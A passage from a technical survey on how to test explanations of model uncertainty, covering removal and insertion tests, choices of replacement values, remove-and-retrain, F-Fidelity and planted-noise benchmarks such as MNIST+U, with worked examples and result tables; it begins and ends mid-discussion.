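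Their insertion test also differs from the direct counterpart described above. They start with the blurred image and first reveal the pixels that lower the entropy most, so the uncertainty should fall quickly, and they report the area above the curve. This measures how well the attribution finds the pixels that make the classifier sure, not the ones that confuse it. On MNIST, LIME scored 0.993 out of 1 on insertion, but its removals reduced the entropy by only 2 percent after blurring 5 percent of the image's information, which Perez and colleagues estimated from compressed file sizes. Almost every method scored above 0.95 on insertion, so that score barely distinguished the methods, even though their removal scores at the same 5 percent point ranged from 0.018 to 0.872.

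Perez and colleagues found much smaller reductions for high-resolution photographs of faces. In smile recognition, their method removed 32 percent of the entropy at the 5 percent point, compared with 8 percent for ordinary integrated gradients. Their method follows a path of realistic images from a counterfactual on which the model is nearly certain, and the gap suggests that the path matters more when the images are complex.

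Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Gradient-based Uncertainty Attribution for Explainable Bayesian Deep Learning*, used nearly the same reduction curve but restricted it to epistemic uncertainty, measured by the mutual information of a deep ensemble. They expected blurring to increase aleatoric uncertainty, so a fall in it would be the wrong criterion for this kind of image test. They blurred at most 2 or 5 percent of the pixels and reported medians, because blurring moved some images out of distribution. Their method, UA-Backprop, propagates the uncertainty back from the class probabilities to the pixels so that the pixel scores add up to the total uncertainty.

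They summarised each curve by the largest reduction reached and by an area that is smaller when the reduction comes early. UA-Backprop had the best average over four image datasets on both measures, with a largest reduction of 0.607 and an area of 0.614. The rest of the ranking depended on the measure. Blur IG, a version of integrated gradients whose path runs through blurred images, had the second-best largest reduction, at 0.581. Its area of 0.662 tied with the raw gradient and was worse than those of the other gradient-based methods, because it needed more pixels to reach its reduction. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, no method removed more than 32 percent of the uncertainty with 5 percent of the pixels, while on each of the other datasets the best method removed about 90 percent or more. The low figure could mean that all the explanations were poor or that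 the uncertainty on those images does not come from a few pixels, and the removal test alone cannot distinguish the two.

Scores for the same method also vary widely between the two image studies. CLUE, the counterfactual method of Antorán and colleagues, changes an image, and comparing the original with the changed version gives an attribution. With this attribution, uncertainty at the 5 percent point on MNIST fell by 29 percent in Perez and colleagues' experiment and by 87 percent in Wang and colleagues'. The two groups measured different quantities, total entropy in one study and mutual information in the other, and defined the 5 percent differently.

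For some measures, even the expected direction of the curve changes. Jeong, Kaplan and colleagues (2026), in *Visualizing Uncertainty*, explain a quantity called vacuity, which stands for missing evidence. Their network gives each of $K$ classes a non-negative amount of evidence $e_k$, and the vacuity is

$$u=\frac{K}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}(e_k+1)}.$$

With two classes and 8 units of evidence for each, the vacuity is 2/18, or 0.11. If a tester blanks out a region and only 2 units remain for each class, it rises to 2/6, or 0.33, and with no evidence it is 1. Removing the parts of an image that supply evidence therefore raises vacuity, and a test that gives higher scores for a falling curve would give a low score to an explanation that correctly identified those parts. Dissonance, the conflict between evidence for different classes, can be calculated from the same network and can fall when the tester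 removes one side of the conflict. A map of missing evidence and a map of conflicting evidence can therefore require opposite results from the same removal, so the tester has to work out the expected direction from the measure's definition before drawing the curve.

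## Choosing what replaces a removed feature

A model needs a value for every feature, so a removal test has to replace the value it takes away. The measured uncertainty then depends on the replacement as well as on the loss of the original. Tests of explanations for predictions have the same problem. In *F-Fidelity*, Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) point out that a photograph with blacked-out patches is unlike any natural image, so the model's answer may be unreliable however good the explanation was. With uncertainty, the error also tends to be upward, because people rely on epistemic uncertainty to detect off-distribution inputs, so it should rise on them. An unnatural replacement can therefore add more uncertainty than the removed feature caused, which gives a correct explanation a bad score. Schiller and colleagues regard this as a fundamental limitation of removal tests.

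### An example with two correlated features

Suppose a model monitors a boiler with two thermometers mounted side by side. It also receives the date, which it ignores. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be the two readings, measured as deviations from the average temperature. In the training data they always agree. The model's uncertainty is

$$u(x)=x_1^2+3\,(x_1-x_2)^2 .$$

The first term is aleatoric. Outcomes are noisier at extreme temperatures, and the model happens to calculate this noise from thermometer 1 alone. The second term is epistemic. The ensemble members' predictions differ when the thermometer readings differ, because the training data contained no such cases.

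Both thermometers now read 2, so the uncertainty is 4, all of it from the first term. A correct explanation gives the whole score to thermometer 1 and zero to thermometer 2 and the date. But if the tester replaces $x_1$ with its mean, 0, the uncertainty triples to $0+3\cdot 4=12$. Replacing the date changes nothing, so after one step an explanation that wrongly ranked the date first looks better than the correct one.

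The table compares two ways to replace a removed feature, with its mean or with its most likely value given the remaining features. As long as one thermometer remains, the most likely reading of the other is also 2.

| Order of removal | Relative uncertainty, mean | Area | Relative uncertainty, most likely value | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer 1, thermometer 2, date | 1, 3, 0, 0 | 1.17 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.50 |
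| Thermometer 1, date, thermometer 2 | 1, 3, 3, 0 | 2.17 | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.83 |
| Thermometer 2, thermometer 1, date | 1, 4, 0, 0 | 1.50 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.50 |
| Date, thermometer 1, thermometer 2 | 1, 1, 3, 0 | 1.50 | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.83 |

The top two rows both fit the correct explanation, because thermometer 2 and the date are tied at zero. With mean replacement their areas average 1.67, which is worse than the 1.50 for the explanation that puts the irrelevant date first.

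Using the most likely value removes the artificial rise, but the area is now 0.50 whichever thermometer is removed first, so the test can no longer show which one the model uses. Mean replacement does show it, with areas of 1.17 and 1.50. Mean replacement measures the effect of changing a feature by itself, while using the most likely value measures the effect of losing the information the feature carries. When features are strongly correlated, a tester can report both.

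### Fixed values and resampled values

A fixed replacement, such as zero or the training mean, needs no extra model and gives the same result every time. It also suits attribution methods that measure contributions relative to the same reference input, because the test and the attribution then make the same comparison. For text, the usual fixed replacement is a mask token or a vector of zeros. In images, zero usually means black, which can be a meaningful colour. MNIST digits are white on black, for example, so setting pixels to zero erases parts of the digit but leaves the background unchanged.

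The rise in the thermometer example does not depend on an invented formula. In ordinary linear regression with two standardised features and correlation $\rho$, and leaving the intercept aside, the epistemic variance of a prediction is proportional to

$$\frac{x_1^2-2\rho x_1x_2+x_2^2}{1-\rho^2}.$$

With $\rho=0.9$ and both features at 2, this gives 4.2. Setting the first feature to its mean raises the result to 21.1, five times the starting value. Setting it instead to 1.8, the value the other feature predicts, gives 4.0.

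Bley and colleagues resampled removed features from a kernel density estimate of the training data. It places a Gaussian bump of width $h$ on every training example, and they chose $h$ by maximum likelihood. To fill in the removed features of an input $x$, such an estimate weights each training example $x^{(n)}$ by its closeness on the set $K$ of kept features:

$$w_n\propto\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x_K-x^{(n)}_K\rVert^2}{2h^2}\right).$$

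A random draw with these weights picks one example. That example's values for the removed features, plus Gaussian noise of width $h$, become the replacements. In the boiler data, the draw would nearly always pick a moment when the second thermometer showed about the same temperature as the first.

This keeps correlated features consistent, but only as far as the training data allow. When many features are kept, one neighbour can take almost all the weight, and the procedure in effect copies the missing values from it. Highly uncertain inputs may also be far from every training example before the test begins, which leaves little basis for saying which values would be natural.

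Resampling also changes where the curve ends. Once the tester has replaced every feature, the input is a random draw that resembles the training data, so its expected uncertainty is roughly the average for such data rather than zero. For the highly uncertain inputs that Bley and colleagues used, uncertainty should fall toward that average under almost any ranking. It should rise for inputs that start below the average, as some of Schiller and colleagues' random inputs probably did. This may help explain the areas above 1 that Schiller and colleagues found on the wine data. Their own explanation is that when the ensemble's variance starts low, a minor change caused by the replacement is large in relative terms. Comparing each ranking with random orders on the same inputs corrects for both effects.

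### Blurring

Blurring destroys detail in an image but keeps its coarse colours and layout. Perez and colleagues chose it because other ways of masking pixels took the images much further from the training data. For each task, they used the narrowest blur that maximised the model's uncertainty about fully blurred images, because a wider blur moves the images further from the training data. When they set the width arbitrarily high for a classifier that detects bags under the eyes, the attribution methods scored lower. Maps that score whole regions instead of single pixels were less sensitive to the blur width.

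Wang and colleagues used nearly the opposite rule. For each image, they tried blur widths from 0 to 20 in steps of 0.2 and kept the one that gave the lowest uncertainty. They argued that a fixed width would have no effect on some images and push others off-distribution. But the search makes the test lenient, because it takes the best of about 100 blurs and the reduction curve then keeps only the best point reached so far. Even poorly chosen pixels may therefore produce some reduction, and the comparison didn't include randomly chosen pixels to show how much. The different rules are another reason why CLUE, the method of Antorán and colleagues, did so much better on MNIST in this study than in the one by Perez and colleagues.

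#### Dividing the uncertainty backwards through the network

UA-Backprop, Wang and colleagues' method, works in three steps:

1. It divides the uncertainty among the classes. The entropy formulas are sums over classes, so each class has its own term. If two ensemble members give "4" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the mutual information is 0.53 bits, and the classes 4 and 9 receive 0.27 bits each.
2. It passes these amounts to the logits, the raw class scores from which each network computes its probabilities. The slopes of a class probability with respect to the logits determine the shares, which the method rescales to add up to 1.
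3. It makes a pixel map for each logit with FullGrad, an existing method that combines gradients at the input with gradients at the constant terms of every layer. After rescaling each map to sum to 1, it multiplies the map by the logit's amount, adds the maps over the classes and averages them over the ensemble.

The pixel scores add up to the uncertainty because step 3 rescales them. Almost any map's scores would do so after the same step, so the sum is not evidence that the map is faithful. The rescaling is a softmax, which is always positive, so even a pixel that the network ignores gets a small score, and the map cannot show that a pixel reduces uncertainty. Wang and colleagues wanted positive scores because they see uncertainty as the result of imperfections in the data.

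They tested epistemic maps from ensembles of five networks on the 500 most uncertain images in each dataset, except MNIST, where they used the top 100. SVHN, one of the four datasets, contains photographs of house numbers. The table shows the largest share of the uncertainty that each method removed with up to 5 percent of the pixels.

| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
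| UA-Backprop | 0.850 | 0.848 | 0.302 | 0.758 |
| Raw gradient | 0.741 | 0.798 | 0.276 | 0.705 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.779 | 0.800 | 0.255 | 0.735 |
| FullGrad | 0.869 | 0.772 | 0.274 | 0.709 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.725 | 0.827 | 0.270 | 0.773 |
| Blur IG | 0.515 | 0.971 | 0.318 | 0.896 |
| CLUE | 0.874 | 0.628 | 0.148 | 0.352 |
| δ-CLUE | 0.901 | 0.577 | 0.150 | 0.295 |

SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, and δ-CLUE, a variant of CLUE, produces a varied set of counterfactuals. UA-Backprop has the best average but is not first on any dataset at this setting. Wang and colleagues write that it ranks among the top three on all datasets, but on MNIST it is fourth here, behind both versions of CLUE and plain FullGrad. It performs consistently across datasets, while every competitor does badly on at least one.

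Blur IG ranks first on all three colour photograph datasets. Its path runs through blurred images, so it treats a missing pixel much as the test does. This similarity may help Blur IG, but it cannot be enough by itself, because the method ranks last on MNIST and did poorly in the experiments of Perez and colleagues. The possible advantage is still a reason to repeat a comparison with a second kind of replacement before declaring a winner.

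CLUE's scores are much lower on datasets other than MNIST. It uses a generative model to produce the more certain version of the image, and Wang and colleagues attribute the lower scores to such models' difficulty with complex images. A generator that redraws a photograph inaccurately changes many pixels for reasons unrelated to the classifier's uncertainty, and the difference map includes all of these changes. CLUE is also slower than UA-Backprop because it solves a new optimisation problem for each image. It took about 18 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image, while UA-Backprop took about half a second.

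#### Adding up slopes along a path of realistic images

Perez and colleagues also use a counterfactual image, but only as a starting point. They train a variational autoencoder, a generative model that compresses images into short codes and decodes codes back into images. They then search for a code whose decoded image resembles the original and keeps its predicted class, but has near-zero entropy. They also search for the code that best reproduces the original. Decoding the points on a straight line between the two codes gives a sequence of realistic images that runs from a low-entropy digit to the uncertain one.

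Let $\alpha$ run from 0 to 1 along this sequence. The score of pixel $i$ adds up the slope of the entropy multiplied by the pixel's change:

$$a_i=\int_0^1\frac{\partial H}{\partial x_i}\,\frac{dx_i}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha .$$

A short straight path from the reproduction to the original corrects the autoencoder's errors. The scores then add up to the original image's entropy minus the starting image's, which is nearly all of the original's entropy because the starting image has almost none. This sum follows from the model's gradients, unlike in UA-Backprop, which uses rescaling. Pixels that make the classifier more certain can receive negative scores.

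Ordinary integrated gradients follows a straight path to the input image, often starting from a black image. The images in between look like nothing in the training data, so the method uses gradients from regions where the model's behaviour is arbitrary. Off-distribution inputs can therefore distort an attribution just as they can distort a test.

Perez and colleagues found that attributions from earlier counterfactual methods performed poorly on standard measures for image maps. The table shows how much these attributions reduced uncertainty at the 5 percent point for two greyscale datasets, one of digits and one of clothing (Fashion-MNIST), and for three classifiers of facial features.

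| Method | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | Smiles | Arched eyebrows | Bags under eyes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLUE | 0.289 | 0.076 | 0.028 | 0.043 | 0.007 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.508 | 0.196 | 0.076 | 0.097 | 0.117 |
| Integrated gradients from a counterfactual | 0.872 | 0.431 | 0.176 | 0.213 | 0.153 |
| Path of realistic images | 0.866 | 0.386 | 0.318 | 0.243 | 0.173 |

CLUE scores below even ordinary integrated gradients on all five tasks. Its insertion scores are also low on MNIST, but on two of the facial tasks they are close to or slightly higher than those of ordinary integrated gradients.

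CLUE's removal score may be low partly because of how the test works. If the counterfactual closes the open loop of a digit, the difference map marks the gap where ink is missing. Blurring those blank pixels does not add the missing stroke, so the uncertainty may not fall. The map can correctly show what would make the classifier certain and still score badly in a test that only removes features.

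But this can't be the whole reason, because integrated gradients from a counterfactual also start from pixel differences and do very well on the digits. They multiply each difference by the slope of the entropy, which discards differences that don't matter to the classifier. The results are therefore evidence against using the raw difference as an attribution, and much weaker evidence against counterfactuals. On the greyscale images, a straight line from the counterfactual does slightly better than the path of realistic images. The realistic path does better only on faces, where a straight line is more likely to pass through unnatural images.

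### Adding noise

Instead of choosing a replacement, a tester can add random noise to a feature. Iversen, Witzke and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Drivers of Predictive Aleatoric Uncertainty*, did this for regression networks with two outputs, a predicted mean $\hat\mu$ and a predicted variance $\hat\sigma^2$. They treat the predicted variance as the aleatoric uncertainty and explain it by applying an ordinary explanation method to the second output. Their test has four steps:

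1. Calculate the rank correlation between the predicted variance and the squared error $(y-\hat\mu)^2$ over the test set.
2. Average the absolute attribution scores over the test set and select the three features with the highest averages.
3. Add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 to those features and predict the variances again.
4. Calculate the correlation between the new variances and the original squared errors, and subtract the first correlation.

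A faithful explanation should give a negative result, because noise in the features that drive the predicted variance should make that variance a poorer guide to the errors. Iversen and colleagues compared three versions of their method with CLUE and with InfoSHAP, which calculates Shapley values for a separate model of the errors. The figures are averages and standard deviations over 12 folds of the data.

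| Method | Ailerons | Red Wine | Synthetic data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance output, Shapley values | −0.171 ± 0.026 | 0.003 ± 0.018 | −0.158 ± 0.032 |
| Variance output, integrated gradients | −0.139 ± 0.064 | −0.001 ± 0.017 | −0.167 ± 0.026 |
| Variance output, LRP | −0.083 ± 0.042 | −0.004 ± 0.020 | −0.154 ± 0.028 |
| InfoSHAP | −0.099 ± 0.036 | −0.001 ± 0.054 | −0.082 ± 0.023 |
| CLUE | −0.025 ± 0.009 | 0.000 ± 0.016 | −0.009 ± 0.015 |

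On Ailerons, which has 40 features and 13,750 examples, noise in the features selected by the Shapley version reduced the correlation by 0.171, compared with 0.025 for the features selected by CLUE. On Red Wine, which has 1,599 examples, the reduction was near zero for every method. Iversen and colleagues attribute this to the lack of data, which makes uncertainty harder both to learn and to explain.

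A rank correlation has an advantage over an area under a curve because it stays the same if the noise makes inputs unnatural and raises every predicted variance without changing their order. A rise that differs between inputs can still change the score.

The score's weakness is that it depends on the true errors, so it does not test the explanation against the model alone. Suppose the predicted variance depends on a single feature and the explanation identifies it perfectly. If the variance has a correlation of 0.30 with the squared errors, adding enough noise to the feature can bring the correlation close to zero, for a score of about −0.30. If the variance is unrelated to the errors, there is no correlation to reduce, and the same explanation scores about zero. If the model relies on a misleading feature and the correlation is −0.10, the noise raises it to near zero and the score is about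 +0.10, so an explanation that exposed a defect in the model would look unfaithful.

The zeros on Red Wine could therefore come from poor explanations or from variances that were poor guides to the errors in the first place. Correlating the predicted variances before and after the noise is added would test the model without using the errors, so the tester wouldn't need labels.

The test also evaluates a single feature ranking for the whole dataset, so an explanation method can pass by finding the features that matter on average, even if its explanations of individual inputs are wrong. InfoSHAP's results also depend on the quality of both its Shapley values and its separate error model.

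### Retraining on altered inputs

If the altered inputs are unfamiliar to the model, the tester can train a new model on them. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced this approach as ROAR ("remove and retrain"). The tester removes the top-ranked features from every example, trains a new model on the altered data and measures how far its accuracy falls. A large fall suggests that the removed features were informative. The procedure requires five training runs for each combination of explanation method and amount removed, so comparing five methods at five amounts takes 125 runs, or 1,250 if the model is an ensemble of ten networks.

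Retraining also makes the test less faithful to the original model, which is a more serious problem than the computing time. *GANMEX (2020)*, a paper on counterfactual references for image explanations, notes that ROAR measures a series of retrained models and not the particular model that the explanation describes. Its results therefore mainly show which features matter in the dataset. In the boiler example, a model retrained without thermometer 1 learns to use thermometer 2, so its performance hardly changes and the correct explanation gets no credit. The paper that introduced ROAR acknowledges that when features are completely redundant, the measured accuracy might not fall until all of them are removed.

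Substituting a retrained model for the original is even worse for epistemic uncertainty, which depends on what a model saw in training. Suppose a classifier is unsure about a digit because the image contains a scanner speck, and specks were rare in its training images. If the tester removes the specks from the training images and retrains, the new classifier will have different gaps in its knowledge. Its uncertainty is little evidence of whether the speck caused the original classifier's uncertainty.

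Retraining can also reward the wrong property of an explanation. Zheng and colleagues describe how the shape of the removed area can reveal the answer. If an explanation marks the outline of a bird, the blank area is bird-shaped, and the new model can learn to recognise the bird from that shape. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found that processing a finished map without using the model or the data often improved its ROAR score. Such processing cannot add information about the model, so the higher score is not evidence of a better explanation. They traced the effect to an advantage for blurry maps, which appeared on three image datasets and in ROAD, a variant of the benchmark.

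F-Fidelity, Zheng and colleagues' procedure, replaces the many retrainings with one. The tester fine-tunes a copy of the model on inputs with random features removed, up to a fixed fraction. The tester then removes a random subset of the top-ranked features, within the same limit, so the altered inputs resemble those used in fine-tuning. The same copy is used to test every explanation, and because the fine-tuning masks were random, they contain no information about any explanation.

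The F-Fidelity paper checked its procedure by adding increasing amounts of noise to good explanations, which gave a known order from best to worst. It then scored how well each removal test recovered that order over all amounts removed, with 1 meaning perfect agreement and −1 a complete reversal. On CIFAR-100 with maps from Grad-CAM, a standard explanation method for image classifiers, the ordinary test scored −0.81 and ROAR −0.99, so both ranked noisier maps higher. F-Fidelity scored 0.60. With another explanation method, the respective scores were 0.68, 0.66 and 1.00. On a dataset of human movements, all three recovered the order perfectly, so the damage from off-distribution inputs depends heavily on the data and the explanation.

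These experiments measured changes in classification accuracy. Applying the idea to uncertainty means fine-tuning every member of an ensemble, which changes the uncertainty being tested. The members learn to agree on inputs with missing features, so their epistemic uncertainty on those inputs should fall, and it may also change on intact inputs. A tester can check for the second change by comparing the original ensemble's uncertainties on intact inputs with those of the fine-tuned copy. If the two ensembles rank the inputs differently, the test results can't be used to judge an explanation of the original.

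## Planting a known source of uncertainty

In a planted-source test, the experimenter builds data in which a few chosen features set the amount of noise, trains a model on that data, and checks whether the explanation finds those features. This gives the experimenter a known answer to compare the explanation against, which a removal test does not. Scoring the explanation also doesn't require altering any inputs, so the experimenter doesn't have to choose replacement values. However, the known answer describes the data, and the model may have learned something else.

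### Scoring an explanation against the planted features

The test has four steps:

1. Generate data, or add columns to existing data, so that a set $G$ of $K$ features determines how noisy the outcome is.
2. Train the model, including its uncertainty estimate, on these data.
3. Check that the uncertainty estimate follows the planted noise.
4. Explain the uncertainty of the test inputs and score how well each explanation picks out $G$.

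Iversen and colleagues adapted two scores for step 4 from earlier work on explanations of predictions. Relevance rank accuracy is the share of the planted features that appear among the $K$ highest-ranked features. Relevance mass accuracy is the share of the total score that falls on the planted features. If $a_i$ is the size of feature $i$'s score, ignoring its sign, and $T_K$ is the set of the $K$ features with the largest $a_i$, then

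$$\text{rank accuracy}=\frac{|T_K\cap G|}{K},\qquad \text{mass accuracy}=\frac{\sum_{i\in G}a_i}{\sum_i a_i}.$$

Suppose there are five features, and the experimenter has planted noise in A and B:

| Feature | Planted | First explanation | Second explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| B | yes | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| C | no | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| D | no | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| E | no | 0.05 | 0.19 |
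| **Rank accuracy** | | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| **Mass accuracy** | | 0.60 | 0.43 |

The first explanation ranks A and C highest, so it finds one of the two planted features, but 60 percent of its total score is on the two planted features. The second has a perfect ranking, but its five scores are almost equal. A random ranking has an average rank accuracy of 2/5, or 0.40, and an explanation with five equal scores has a mass accuracy of 0.40. The second explanation is therefore hardly better than no explanation when measured by mass accuracy.

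Testers can calculate both scores locally or globally. For a local score, they evaluate each input's explanation separately and then average the results. For a global score, they first average the sizes of the attributions over many inputs and then evaluate that average. The global score is a more lenient test because errors that vary between inputs tend to cancel out.

### Five noise features among 75

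The main benchmark of this kind is by Iversen and colleagues, who published it at the IJCAI conference in 2025. Each example has 75 independent, normally distributed features. Seventy of them, $v_1,\dots,v_{70}$, determine the mean of the outcome, and the other five, $u_1,\dots,u_5$, determine its noise:

$$\mu=\sum_{j=1}^{70}\beta_j v_j,\qquad \sigma=\Big|\gamma_0+\sum_{i}\gamma_i u_i+\sum_{i\le j}\gamma_{ij}u_iu_j+\delta\Big| .$$

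The coefficients $\gamma$ are between 0.5 and 1 in size, so that no term is negligible, and $\delta$ is a small random error. The outcome is normally distributed with mean $\mu$ and variance $2\sigma^2+0.02$. The 41,500 examples are split into 32,000 for training, 8,000 for validation and 1,500 for testing. Iversen and colleagues expect the same features to often affect both the mean and the noise in real data, but they kept the two groups of features separate to make the correct answer unambiguous.

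Variance feature attribution is their name for explaining the variance output of a regression network. The network first learns to predict the mean by minimising the squared error. Training then continues with a loss that involves both outputs:

$$L=\sum_i\left[\log\hat\sigma^2(x_i)+\frac{(y_i-\hat\mu(x_i))^2}{\hat\sigma^2(x_i)}\right].$$

The first term penalises large variances, and the second penalises variances that are small compared with the actual error. For a given input, the expected loss is lowest when $\hat\sigma^2$ equals the expected squared error.

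*Explaining Predictive Uncertainty with Information Theoretic Shapley Values* (Watson, O'Hara and colleagues, 2023) introduces InfoSHAP. For regression, a base model predicts the outcome, an auxiliary model learns to predict the logarithm of the base model's squared errors, and Shapley values explain the auxiliary model. The explanation can therefore be faithful only to the auxiliary model. If the base model has its own uncertainty estimate, InfoSHAP does not use it. For classification, InfoSHAP explains the entropy of the classifier's own probabilities, so this limitation does not apply.

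The table shows local scores for the noise formula above ("complex") and for a simpler version in which $\sigma$ is the sum of the absolute values of the five noise features.

| Method | Rank accuracy, simple | Rank accuracy, complex | Mass accuracy, simple | Mass accuracy, complex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance output, Shapley values | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Variance output, integrated gradients | 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
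| Variance output, LRP | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.26 |
| InfoSHAP | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| CLUE | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

With complex noise, the Shapley version finds an average of 3.5 of the five planted features, a score of 0.70. A random ranking would score about 0.07 (5/75), so CLUE, which compares the input with a more certain counterfactual, does no better than chance in any column. The three versions of variance feature attribution explain the same kind of network, so the gap between 0.70 and 0.38 reflects the explanation methods. InfoSHAP explained boosted decision trees instead of the network, so differences between its scores and the others may also reflect the difference in models.

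Iversen and colleagues also calculated global scores for three groups of test inputs: the 200 with the highest predicted uncertainty, the 200 with the lowest, and 200 chosen at random.

| Method | Global rank accuracy, highest uncertainty | Random inputs | Lowest uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance output, Shapley values | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Variance output, integrated gradients | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
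| Variance output, LRP | 1.00 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| InfoSHAP | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| CLUE | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

Averaging and the choice of inputs help explain why CLUE scored 0.85 on the most uncertain inputs but only 0.07 locally. Its global mass accuracy on the most uncertain inputs was just 0.08, so it resembles the second explanation in the five-feature example, with the planted features slightly ahead of 70 others that have nearly equal scores. Averaging 200 explanations reveals a small, consistent lead that random variation can hide in a single explanation. The local score also covers the whole test set, not just the most uncertain inputs. On random inputs, CLUE was at chance even after averaging, perhaps because there is little uncertainty for a counterfactual to remove. A developer could therefore use CLUE's average ranking to find out what tends to make this model very unsure, but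 the benchmark gives a doctor no reason to rely on a single CLUE explanation.

The mass scores also show a difference that the rankings don't. Global mass accuracy fell from 0.51 on the most uncertain inputs to 0.19 on the least uncertain for integrated gradients, but rose from 0.54 to 0.62 for Shapley values. This may be because the two methods compare an input with different references. Shapley values use the average over many background inputs, so the noise features of a very certain input can receive large negative scores for keeping the uncertainty below average. Integrated gradients use a single reference input. If the variance there is also low, there is little difference to attribute, and small errors in the network make up a larger share of the total.

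### Planted noise in real tables and images

Most real data are harder to handle than independent normal features, so Iversen and colleagues added five noise features and matching noise in the outcome to three real datasets: Red Wine, Ailerons and LSAT, which records law students' academic performance.

Scores on different datasets are hard to compare because the score expected by chance depends on the number of features. Red Wine has 11 original features, so a random ranking would score 5/16, or 0.31, on average. Ailerons has 40, so chance is 5/45, or 0.11. With simple noise, CLUE's rank accuracy of 0.38 on Red Wine is barely above chance, although it is more than five times its score on the synthetic data. The Shapley version of variance feature attribution scored 0.85 on Red Wine and 0.88 on Ailerons, well above chance on both.

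Real data also contain noise that nobody planted. For example, if experts disagree more about strong wines, alcohol content is a source of uncertainty. An explanation that attributes uncertainty to it gets a lower mass accuracy, because the scoring treats everything outside the five added columns as irrelevant. A mass accuracy below 1 on such data therefore does not necessarily mean that the explanation is wrong.

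For images, Iversen and colleagues built MNIST+U, a set of 500,000 pictures. Each shows two handwritten digits, one white and one grey, in different corners of a 64-by-64 canvas. The label is a random draw from a normal distribution whose mean is the white digit and whose standard deviation is the grey digit. A correct explanation of the variance should therefore mark the grey digit. The table shows where each method's scores fell, with a margin of two pixels around each digit.

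| Explanation of the variance | Share of score on the grey digit | Share on the white digit |
|---|---|---|
| Variance output, LRP | 0.94 | 0.03 |
| InfoSHAP | 0.55 | 0.18 |
| Variance output, Shapley values | 0.54 | 0.13 |
| CLUE | 0.43 | 0.27 |
| Variance output, integrated gradients | 0.38 | 0.62 |

The methods rank differently here than on the tables. LRP was no better than integrated gradients on the synthetic data, but here it does much better, and the Shapley version is no longer the best. Integrated gradients put more of their score on the digit unrelated to the noise. The network is probably not the cause, because LRP found the grey digit through the same variance output. Brightness may be the cause. Integrated gradients multiply slopes by the difference between each pixel and the reference, so with a black reference a white pixel gets more weight than a grey one with the same slope.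 Iversen and colleagues instead point to earlier findings that the method picks out isolated pixels in images. Either way, success on tables is weak evidence that a method will work on images.

### Separating the model's failures from the explanation's

A low score can mean that the explanation misdescribes the model, or that the model never learned the planted noise. In a second version of the experiment with real tables, Iversen and colleagues used the complex noise formula but copied every training example 50 times, drawing new noise features and new noise for each copy. InfoSHAP's rank accuracy rose from 0.41 to 0.72 on Red Wine and from 0.52 to 0.88 on Ailerons, even though the noise was more complicated. The explanation method was the same in both versions, so the scores most likely improved because the auxiliary model had more data from which to learn the noise. Much of InfoSHAP's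 earlier deficit therefore probably came from the model.

Watson and colleagues' test shows the same dependence. They drew ten uniformly distributed features and let the first five determine the noise and the last five the mean. After training on 2,000 examples, they measured the width of the range covering 90 percent of each feature's Shapley values in the auxiliary model. The widths were 0.53 to 1.50 for the noise features and 0.10 to 0.18 for the mean features, so the method separated the two groups clearly. They then increased the training set to 5,000 examples and deleted random entries from the table. With half the entries missing, the auxiliary model had less to learn from, and the same explanation method ranked a noise feature above a mean feature with probability 0.68, compared with 0.5 for a random ranking.

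An inaccurate mean can also make a correct explanation look wrong. The variance output learns the expected squared error, which has two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y-\hat\mu)^2\big]=\sigma^2+(\mu-\hat\mu)^2 .$$

Suppose the true noise variance is 1, but the network's predicted mean is off by 1 whenever feature $v_7$ is large. The best variance output for those inputs is 2, and a faithful explanation attributes the increase to $v_7$. The test counts this as a mistake because $v_7$ is not a planted feature. It also counts a faithful explanation as mistaken if the data contains a close copy of a planted feature and the network uses the copy.

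A high score can also mislead, because a method can find the planted features without using the model's uncertainty estimate. Correlating each column with the base model's squared errors could do this, and InfoSHAP works in a similar way. If a network's variance output were stuck at a constant, a faithful explanation would give every feature zero, but InfoSHAP would still identify the planted features and score higher. A user who wants to know where the outcome is noisy may prefer InfoSHAP's result, but it is wrong for a user who wants to know why the network reports a certain variance.

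Step 3 of the procedure therefore connects the test to fidelity. Iversen and colleagues checked that their models were well calibrated and that the predicted variance was related to the errors. With artificial data, a tester can also compare the predicted variance with the true $\sigma^2$. This is much more informative than comparing it with single squared errors, because an input with high noise often has a small error by chance. A good match still does not show which features the model uses. To find out, the tester can redraw one feature at a time from its own distribution and measure how much the predicted variance changes. When the features are independent, the redrawn inputs remain as natural as the originals, so this check avoids the main difficulty of removal tests. If redrawing a planted feature has no effect on the predicted variance, a low score for that feature is correct.

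### Planting a gap in the model's knowledge

Noise in the outcome creates aleatoric uncertainty. To plant epistemic uncertainty, the experimenter has to show the model something unfamiliar. Iversen and colleagues do not address this problem and cite Brown and Talbert (2022) for work on it.

Watson and colleagues trained boosted trees on four small classification datasets, including breast cancer and diabetes data, and then added a little Gaussian noise to one randomly chosen feature in the test set. The altered values rarely fell outside the range of the training data, but the entropy of the predictions was high. In plots of the Shapley values before and after the change, the altered feature stood out with large positive or negative scores. Watson and colleagues conclude that the method correctly attributes the excess entropy, but they report no numerical score and no comparison with other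 methods.

The same experiment could produce a number. Their Shapley values add up to the input's uncertainty minus the average uncertainty of a fixed background. If $x'$ is the input after the change, then

$$u(x')-u(x)=\sum_i\big[\phi_i(x')-\phi_i(x)\big],$$

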